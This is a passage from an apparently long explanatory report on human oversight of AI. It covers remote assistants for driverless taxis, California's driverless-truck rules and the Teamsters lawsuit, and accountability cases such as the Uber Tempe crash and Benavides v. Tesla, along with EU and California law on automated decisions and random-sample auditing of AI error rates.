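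A translator paid less per word can still earn more per hour if the work goes fast enough. If an agency pays 60 percent of the old rate for post-editing and the translator works twice as fast, hourly earnings rise by 20 percent. If the draft is poor and the translator works only 1.3 times as fast, hourly earnings fall by 22 percent. The translator bears the risk of a bad draft, since the agency usually sets the rate before anyone knows how much correcting the text will need.

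### Waymo's remote assistants

Driverless taxis show how few people remote oversight can require. On 17 February 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants don't approve trips or watch vehicles continuously, so they are neither in the loop nor fully on it. They manage by exception, responding when a vehicle's software requests help, and the vehicle can reject their advice.

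The 70 people are those on duty at any one moment, so the total number of employees is higher. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If an employee works an average of 35 hours a week, after holidays and illness, each seat needs almost five people and 70 seats need about 340.

Waymo's vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides a week. If a human driver could manage two rides an hour, those rides would take 200,000 hours of driving, or about 5,700 drivers on the same 35-hour week. The remote assistants therefore number about 6 percent of the drivers who would otherwise do the work. For assistants alone to reach the old number of drivers, the service would have to carry 17 times as many rides with the same number of assistants per ride. (Some passengers would have walked or driven themselves if there were no Waymo, so the real number of displaced drivers is lower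 than 5,700.)

Fleets also create jobs cleaning, charging and repairing the vehicles, collecting the ones that get stuck, and improving the software. To make up the difference, Waymo would need about 1.8 such jobs per vehicle beyond the cleaning and repair jobs that ordinary taxis already support. Few taxi drivers could move straight into the engineering jobs.

Many of the jobs overseeing self-driving cars aren't in the cities where the cars drive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas. Waymo had told a Senate hearing that it had assistants in the Philippines. The overseas assistants need a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies used overseas assistants, so Waymo's offshoring is a choice rather than a technical requirement.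 Waymo keeps a separate team in the United States for harder tasks, such as dealing with emergency services after a collision.

The number of assistants per vehicle will probably fall as the software improves. If Waymo doubled its fleet and each vehicle asked for help half as often, it would need no more assistants than before. Nobody outside the industry can follow this trend, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants step in. But a company that wants to respond quickly during sudden peaks in demand needs more assistants than an average day requires. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes one such peak in December 2025, when a large power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights and left Waymo vehicles stopped in the road.

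### A job that outlived its task

A law or a union contract can directly set the amount of human time required. If every driverless truck must carry a person, each hour on the road still takes an hour of human time, so the headcount condition requires no growth.

In 1937, as diesel locomotives were replacing steam, American railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most of the new engines. The fireman's job on a steam locomotive had been to feed the fire and look after the boiler, and a diesel has no fire. The union argued that a second person in the cab could watch for signals and take over if the driver fell ill. The railways later called the arrangement "featherbedding", or paying people for work that nobody needs.

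A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that diesel locomotives in freight and yard service didn't need firemen. Congress imposed arbitration the following year, and the arbitrators let the railways abolish up to 90 percent of the firemen's posts in those services. Firemen with at least ten years on the job could generally stay, while the railways could dismiss those with less than two years, with severance pay. The two sides settled in 1972, agreeing to phase out the job as its holders left and to keep a fireman's post mainly to train future engineers.

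It was never clearly settled whether full crews improved safety. A federal court struck down Arkansas's full-crew laws after finding that the extra people did little for safety. In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the evidence was mixed and that the legislature should weigh it.

The 1937 agreement preserved firemen's jobs for 35 years, until the final settlement, though it mostly protected the people who already had them. The firemen's case also differs from that of truck drivers in an important way, because the engineer was still in the cab after the fireman left, whereas a driverless truck without its safety operator has nobody on board.

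### California's driverless trucks

California allowed driverless cars on its roads in 2018 but kept its ban on autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. As the state began to reconsider the ban, the Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, asked the legislature to intervene. In January 2023, more than 100 Teamsters joined Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry as she announced a bill to require a human driver in every self-driving semi-truck. Fortune (2023) noted that union leaders talked mostly about public safety, an argument "seemingly tailored to appeal to the driving public".

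The legislature passed that bill in 2023 and a nearly identical one in 2024, both almost unanimously. The bills would have required a human operator until at least 2030, according to the trade publication FleetOwner, which described the campaign as an effort to get an "effective" ban. That description is fair in economic terms, because a company that has to pay for both the autonomous system and a person in the cab saves little on labour and has much less reason to buy the system.

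Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. He said in the first veto that existing regulation was sufficient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). But he also told the state's labour agency to work with interested groups on ways to soften the effect on employment (Office of the Governor, *AB 316 Veto Message*, 2023). A year later, in *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom pointed out that 35 other jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy autonomous vehicles, and called the choice between protecting workers and encouraging innovation a "false binary".

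Aguiar-Curry then proposed a narrower bill to ban autonomous vehicles from delivering to homes and businesses without a human operator. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $25,000, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025). The bill's findings, reproduced by LegiPlex, cite both road safety and a threat to "the livelihoods of thousands of Californians". The Assembly passed the bill in May 2025, but it stalled in the state senate that September, as LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025) records.

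On 28 April 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban on heavy vehicles. Under the new rules, set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer has to go through three stages:

1. It tests its trucks with a safety driver on board for 500,000 miles.
2. It tests them without a driver for another 500,000 miles.
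3. It can then apply to use them commercially.

The safety driver is a temporary requirement that creates very little work. At an average of 50 miles an hour, 500,000 miles take 10,000 hours, which is about five and a half people's work for a year. The Assembly committee notes that only 100,000 of the miles at each testing stage have to be in California. At the same speed, those miles would take one person about a year.

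The rules limit what driverless heavy trucks may carry and where they may go, which leaves human drivers more work that doesn't involve overseeing AI. The trucks may not move household goods, hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads. They must also avoid local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, except on direct routes between places such as depots and distribution centres.

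### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued the DMV on 5 August 2026. California requires a full economic study before an agency adopts a major regulation. The union says the DMV avoided one by using a procedure for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the DMV put the cost at $5.8 million, while the union estimates $288 million in direct costs and almost $576 million in total.

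Press reports differ on how many jobs are at stake. Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* says around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs. In the passage Riquelmy quotes, the complaint says the trucks could "eventually wipe out" the jobs of over 200,000 semi-truck drivers who work as employees. It adds, in a sentence that TopMark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules* also quotes, that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers of lighter commercial vehicles "could also be impacted". Engadget added the two groups together to reach 400,000, although the complaint doesn't say the second group would lose their jobs.

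Even 200,000 is an upper limit, because it counts every employed semi-truck driver in the state. Job losses would reach that number only if driverless trucks took over all their work, including loads that the present rules forbid. According to the union, the DMV claimed that the rules would not eliminate any jobs. That may be close to the truth for the first year, since manufacturers have to start with safety drivers. The DMV and the union could both be roughly right about different periods, so a proper study would have to cover both periods.

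The union's cost estimate is a poor guide to job losses. It consists largely of money that truck companies would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and service technicians, and some of that spending would create work. The estimate matters to the lawsuit because a regulation can count as major if it has large effects of any kind.

R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, accepts that the complaint about procedure "may have merit" but objects that the union wants to restore the ban instead of asking for the missing study. The union does want the court to set the rules aside, but by Riquelmy's account it also asks for a declaration that the rules are major, which would require the state to carry out the study.

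The lawsuit has not stopped the trucks so far. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that days after the union filed it, Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits to test heavy trucks. The rules may still change. According to Teamsters California (2026), Xavier Becerra promised during the 2026 campaign for governor to reverse them.

### Safety and jobs as reasons for an operator

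The union argues that a software fault in a self-driving truck could kill more people than one in a robotaxi, because a loaded truck travels at motorway speed and can weigh 80,000 pounds, up to 16 times as much. It also cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle.

The industry replies that human error causes many crashes and that driverless trucks would save lives. Reason (2023) reported the industry's claim that autonomous vehicles had driven millions of miles in two years with only one serious injury. The Assembly committee's more recent count of crashes reported to federal regulators since 2021 includes 218 that caused injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These figures provide little evidence about trucks because most of the reported crashes happened in California, where heavy autonomous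 trucks were illegal at the time.

The evidence would also have to show what the operator adds. A person who watches a reliable truck drive itself for hours will probably lose concentration, like Bainbridge's plant operators, and may have only seconds to react. An operator could still be useful after the truck has stopped, by setting out warning signs or talking to the police. California's two testing stages will allow some comparison of trucks with and without a person on board, but fatal truck crashes are so rare that there will probably be none in half a million miles of testing at either stage.

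The argument for protecting jobs doesn't depend on any of this. Driving a truck is one of the better-paid jobs open to people without a degree, and a 55-year-old driver can't easily change careers. KQED reported in 2023 that union leaders and drivers expected the first bill to save hundreds of thousands of jobs. If the purpose is to save jobs, the bill should be judged as an employment policy, including its cost. If an operator costs a company $100,000 a year, including benefits, operators for 200,000 trucks would cost $20 billion a year, which customers would largely pay through higher freight prices. The state could instead let the trucks run without operators and spend part of that sum on pensions, retraining or compensation for drivers. A driver might reasonably prefer the operator's job, because a legislature can cut a compensation fund in any budget.

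Opponents of the requirement make several economic arguments. Driverless trucks can run for more of the day, and FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California’s anti-autonomous truck bill* cites studies that found them about 10 percent more efficient. The industry also says the trucks would relieve a driver shortage, as Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. Reason describes a 2022 study in which the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, predicted that long-haul jobs would disappear gradually under slow or medium adoption, as drivers retired and companies didn't replace them.

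Whether automation leads to dismissals depends on its speed. If 3 percent of drivers retire each year and companies hire nobody, the workforce takes about 23 years to halve. Companies that automate more slowly than that need not dismiss anyone, but those that halve their number of drivers in five years must. Even without dismissals, a hiring freeze shuts out young people who want to become drivers.

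R Street accuses the union of using safety language to conceal a case for protecting jobs. That is unfair, because the union openly called the trucks "an existential threat" to its members' livelihoods in its announcement. But R Street has a point about the order of the arguments, because voters who support an operator for safety may not have agreed to pay for one as a jobs programme. R Street also recalls that the early Teamsters, who drove horses, responded to the motor truck by retraining their members and recruiting truck drivers. That worked because motor trucks still needed drivers. If a union tried the same with Waymo's remote assistants, there would be only about 340 people to recruit, half of them overseas.

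### Which jobs survive

When oversight preserves jobs, it tends to favour experienced workers. The arbitrators protected long-serving firemen first. Employers that want reviewers who can recognise a bad output have less use for beginners, whose hiring has already declined in occupations exposed to AI. Remote driving assistance is an exception. Waymo requires a driving licence, a clean record and training, but not years in a previous profession. This opens the work to newcomers, but also makes it easier to move to a country with lower wages.

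Where a reviewer works depends mostly on whether they must be physically present or hold a local qualification. A remote assistant can work from Manila, while a safety operator in a truck on a Californian motorway can't. The typical one-way connection delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad, compared with 150 within the United States. California's new rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff. A requirement for an American licence, which Markey's office favours, would probably bring some of these jobs back to the United States. It would also give Waymo a stronger reason to reduce how often its vehicles use remote assistance.

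Wages depend on how many people can do the checking. Radiologists have kept high pay because a hospital can replace them only with someone who has trained for years. Translators have less protection, since a client who can't read the target language may accept a cheaper post-editor without noticing the difference. A law that requires a truck to carry an operator doesn't guarantee that the operator will earn a driver's wage. If the operator only sits and watches, the company will argue that the job is worth less, and the union will have to bargain over pay separately.

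Few of these arrangements are permanent. The vetoed truck bills would have let their requirement lapse as early as 2030, and California's safety drivers can leave the cab once a manufacturer has completed the required miles. An employer without such a requirement can drop the reviewer whenever a check costs more than it saves, which becomes more likely as the AI improves. A worker who takes a job checking AI may therefore want to ask what would end the employer's need for the check, and whether the contract pays anything if that happens.

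## Accountability: who answers when a reviewed decision goes wrong

A deployer may want a reviewer even when the check saves few jobs and catches few errors, because somebody then answers for the decision. But answering for a decision can mean at least four things:

1. Somebody explains it to the person it affects.
2. Somebody takes the blame if it was wrong.
3. Somebody pays for the harm.
4. Somebody changes the system, or the way people use it, so that the same thing doesn't happen again.

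Suppose Nevada's appeals tool misreads a filing deadline and drafts a ruling that denies a woman 20 weeks of benefits, worth $8,000. The referee has 30 more drafts to clear that day and signs it unread. When the woman complains, the signature shows whom to blame. But the referee can't explain reasoning they never read and won't personally repay the money. They also can't repair the software, which Google built, so the tool may make the same mistake in another referee's case.

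A referee who had read the draft could at least explain it and might have reported the fault. Repayment and repair would still depend on the state and Google.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with certain machines nobody can fairly take the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
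2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer has that control. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict.
4. So nobody has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it.

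Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor and makes them miss an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this mistake doesn't mean the manufacturer built the lift badly.

Matthias rejects the idea that a human reviewer can close the accountability gap. In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, he argues that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. That is true for a remote clinic but not in general, since checking often takes much less time than doing the work. His better argument is that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them. A reviewer who signs off in those conditions accepts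 blame for decisions they cannot control.

The third step is open to challenge. The lift's manufacturer can predict that somebody will be stranded, though not who. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But we often hold people responsible for taking risks even when they don't know who will be harmed, as with a driver who speeds through a village. Many current AI systems also stop learning before release, so the provider can test the version customers will use, even though it can't foresee every output.

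Where a responsibility gap exists, it is mostly a difficulty in assigning blame. A legislature can still make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, and Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe the kind of control that would prevent such a gap. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but think it applies more widely. This control has two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

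Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and would behave differently if the relevant facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it failed when somebody showed it a husky in the snow. Nevada's tool would fail this condition if it rejected every late appeal, including one from a claimant who had been in a coma when the deadline passed.

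Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the condition. The same could happen if Google's engineers knew how often the appeals tool misread deadlines and the referees who signed its drafts did not.

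On this account, being in the loop is not enough for control, because a person can press a button without the information or options needed to influence what matters. It is also not always necessary, since commanders might control a weapon without approving each attack if they understood it well and used it only where it would behave as they intended.

A person can have control in this sense and still make a bad decision. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it and deserves the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. An official who wants to cut spending and a claimant who needs the money could disagree about whether the same benefits system meets that condition.

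### Moral crumple zones

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, noticed that people usually do hold somebody responsible after an accident, but often the wrong person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

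Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, give patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. People blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

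Her essay is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. It is also difficult to apply in practice, because "little control" is a matter of degree. An operator can be careless and still get more than a fair share of the blame.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was "on the loop", meaning her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

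The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver to brake in that situation. Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact.

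Vasquez had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article about the case, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. But she would have had a clear view of Herzberg from about 350 feet away. At 45 miles an hour a car covers 66 feet a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly can stop in about 200 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

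Uber had made a lapse of attention both more likely and more dangerous. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Uber knew that some drivers broke its phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018.

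The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. By law, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, so that was left to prosecutors. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and, as Jones Day (2019) noted, gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to Newsday (2023), she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years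 of supervised probation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

So Vasquez took the criminal blame, Uber paid, and federal investigators explained the crash. Only Uber could make its test cars safer. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking available and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Prosecuting Vasquez may have deterred other safety drivers from using their phones, but it could not have brought about any of those changes.

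The idea of meaningful human control fits the case better than Matthias's gap, which doesn't apply because several people could have prevented the death and the failure of an experimental system was foreseeable. The system failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond properly to a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Vasquez may well have met the tracing condition, since she had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and knew that it was her job to intervene. If so, a company can satisfy that condition through an employee whose working conditions make a lapse likely.

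### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Florida divided the fault for a crash between the driver and the car's manufacturer, Tesla. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

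In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It valued the losses at roughly $130 million, so Tesla owed a third of that, about $43 million, in compensation. Tesla also owed $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The percentage and the division of the damages come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which relayed a report by the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

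Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's automatic speed control. But Tesla had played down the driver's role in a 2016 video, which said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, and it later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. A company that presents the driver as a formality weakens its case when it later argues that the driver was responsible for safety.

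Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. The Chamber wants the court to throw out the verdict, partly because it thinks the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

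The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the $200 million punitive award has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow from the division of fault alone, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still cause less than half of an accident. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant. As a fallback, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia propose limiting the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $172 million.

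As Electrek points out, the jurors at trial also saw internal Tesla evidence and could compare it with how the company had marketed Autopilot. A settlement might not have allowed that comparison.

### When a human role counts in law

Some laws protect people only from decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

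Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a human who does very little. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

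It isn't clear how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on a score. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But a high rate of agreement can't by itself distinguish a careful reviewer from one who reviews in name only, because both will usually agree with an accurate tool.

California has a more precise test. Its privacy rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. For a human's involvement to count, that person must:

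1. know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision,
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Doctors who signed denials without opening patients' files, as former employees said Cigna's did, would fail the second part of this test. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, without human involvement that passes this test will have to tell people in advance and explain its use of the technology if asked. It will usually have to let them opt out too, unless it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A business can still avoid these duties by employing someone who properly reviews the decisions.

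The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems instead of relaxing the rules when a human is present. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these rules are broken, the company, rather than the individual reviewer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time per case.

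These duties don't apply yet. This year's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by December 2027 will come under the stand-alone rules only if somebody substantially modifies them. A company could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without these oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

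### When the manufacturer has to pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

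The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can avoid liability by blaming a human reviewer. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the other person under national law. For example, if a hospital's AI misses a tumour because of a defect and a tired radiologist approves the result, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

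The Florida jury's division worked differently, since Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation. Under a European rule of this kind, Benavides's family could have claimed the whole amount from the manufacturer if they had shown that the car was defective, and would not have had to worry about whether McGee could pay. (They would probably not have received punitive damages on the American scale.)

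The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover wrongly losing a job or loan, or discrimination by itself. People have to rely on other laws for those harms, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI. Many of the decisions that deployers promise a human will review are about jobs, loans and benefits, so the directive leaves out much of the harm that the reviewer is supposed to prevent.

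### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued as follows:

1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
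2. People mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems seem acceptable without fixing them.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the officials who adopted the system or the company that sold it.

The second premise does not hold for every kind of review. Some bail judges improved on the algorithm, and people corrected most of the AI's mistakes in classifying birds. But a policy that requires a human reviewer, without evidence of how well that reviewer performs, provides no way to distinguish these cases from the many in which review failed. The third step is harder to test because it depends on whether governments would have refused to use the same systems without the promise of oversight. If they would have used them anyway, removing the reviewer would remove a weak protection and leave the system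 in place.

Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then to let the public review its case. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. Under his proposal, Nevada would have to test whether referees notice when a draft is wrong before relying on them to do so.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make the related objection that lawmakers add a human without specifying what the human is there to do, assuming that a person and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. They list nine possible roles. A human might correct errors, stop a failing system, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects or slow the process down. A human might also be there to take the blame, to help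 people use the system, to symbolise that somebody is in charge, or to preserve a job, which they call the "warm body" role.

These roles need different working conditions. A referee meant to correct legal errors needs time with the case file and the statute, while one meant to treat claimants with dignity needs to meet them and listen. The roles can also conflict, and a referee meant to slow decisions down will be rated poorly by a manager who rewards speed. If the state wants the referee only to take the blame, putting that in writing would make the policy hard to defend.

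Specifying the reviewer's role gives a court, a union or a claimant something to check, although it doesn't give the reviewer the ability to perform that role. For example, an auditor can test whether "a referee confirms every legal citation", whereas "a human reviews every ruling" is true even if the referee reads nothing.

### The case for a named person

There is still good reason to name the person responsible for a decision. Someone who has lost benefits needs to know where to complain, and "the system decided" doesn't tell them. Most people want a correction more than they want someone to blame. A named reviewer can hear a fact missing from the form, such as a hospital stay, and change the decision if they have the authority.

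The person who signed a decision doesn't have to hear the appeal against it, and often shouldn't. Cigna's refusal to pay for a vitamin D test stood until an outside reviewer overturned it. Appeals also can't replace a check on decisions that nobody contests.

Naming the person responsible for a decision can also make an organisation more careful. A referee who expects to answer for a ruling has a reason to refuse to sign it without, say, half an hour to read it. If enough referees refuse, the department has to slow down, hire people or improve the tool. But this works only if they can refuse without losing their jobs. A contractor whose employer pays by the case and replaces anyone who falls behind faces the same personal risk but has much less influence over how the work is done.

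### Reviewer, deployer or provider

It makes most sense to hold reviewers accountable for what they can control. Vasquez could have put her phone away, and a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. But a reviewer usually can't pay for serious harm, since a safety driver won't earn $43 million in a lifetime. And if an employer punishes reviewers for missing errors but not for wrongly overriding the AI, they have a reason to reject correct outputs to protect themselves.

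The deployer has more control than the reviewer over whether the check works. It decides how many cases each reviewer gets, how much time they have, what information they see and what happens to those who disagree with the AI. It also usually has money or insurance. Making the deployer pay gives it a reason to improve the conditions for review. If only the reviewer is answerable, the deployer can set an impossible pace and keep the savings.

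Some faults are too expensive for any one deployer to fix. Suppose 20 states use the same appeals tool, and a fault in it causes five wrong denials a year in each state, each requiring $5,000 in compensation. Repairing the fault costs $200,000. A state that compensates only its own claimants pays $25,000 a year, so it has little reason to fund the repair alone. If the provider were liable for all 100 denials, it would owe $500,000 a year and would repair the fault at once. The states could get the same result by sharing the cost of the repair or by making the provider liable in their contracts.

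The provider can't control how each state uses the tool. If one state gives its referees two minutes per ruling after Google has warned that they need twenty, the state should pay for the errors that a proper check would have caught.

The claimant shouldn't have to work out who was at fault before she is paid. It would be simpler for the state to compensate her first and then recover a share from Google if the software was defective. The referee who signed without reading could still face discipline, and if the quota left no time to read, the manager who set it should face discipline too.

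## Ways to keep oversight effective as AI does more

A deployer that can't properly check every output can have its reviewers check fewer outputs well, slow the system down, or leave the individual checks to other machines, rather than let reviewers approve outputs they haven't read. Most of these designs guarantee less than a careful reading of every output would, but several guarantee more than a careless reading.

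### Random sampling

Suppose Nevada's employment department picks 300 AI-drafted rulings at random, has a senior referee redo the legal work on each, and finds no mistakes. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen rulings are all correct is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

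If reviewers find no errors in n checks, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) At that confidence level, 300 checks without an error put the error rate below 1 percent, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 checks without an error.

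The bound that sampling puts on the error rate is the same whether the tool has drafted 10,000 rulings or ten million, so reviewers don't need to check more rulings as output grows. At half an hour each, the 300 checks needed to show that a system is fairly good take 150 hours, but the 300,000 needed to show that it is almost perfect take 150,000 hours.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the work they check. If they notice only a share d of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). At the 13.6 percent catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 300 checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is below about 7 percent.

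A sample with no errors can also miss a problem that affects a small group. If seasonal workers bring 1 percent of appeals, about three of the 300 rulings will concern them, and finding no errors in those three rules out only an error rate above 63 percent for that group. The department can sample more of those cases. It also has to draw a new sample when Google changes the tool, because the old one covers only the old version.

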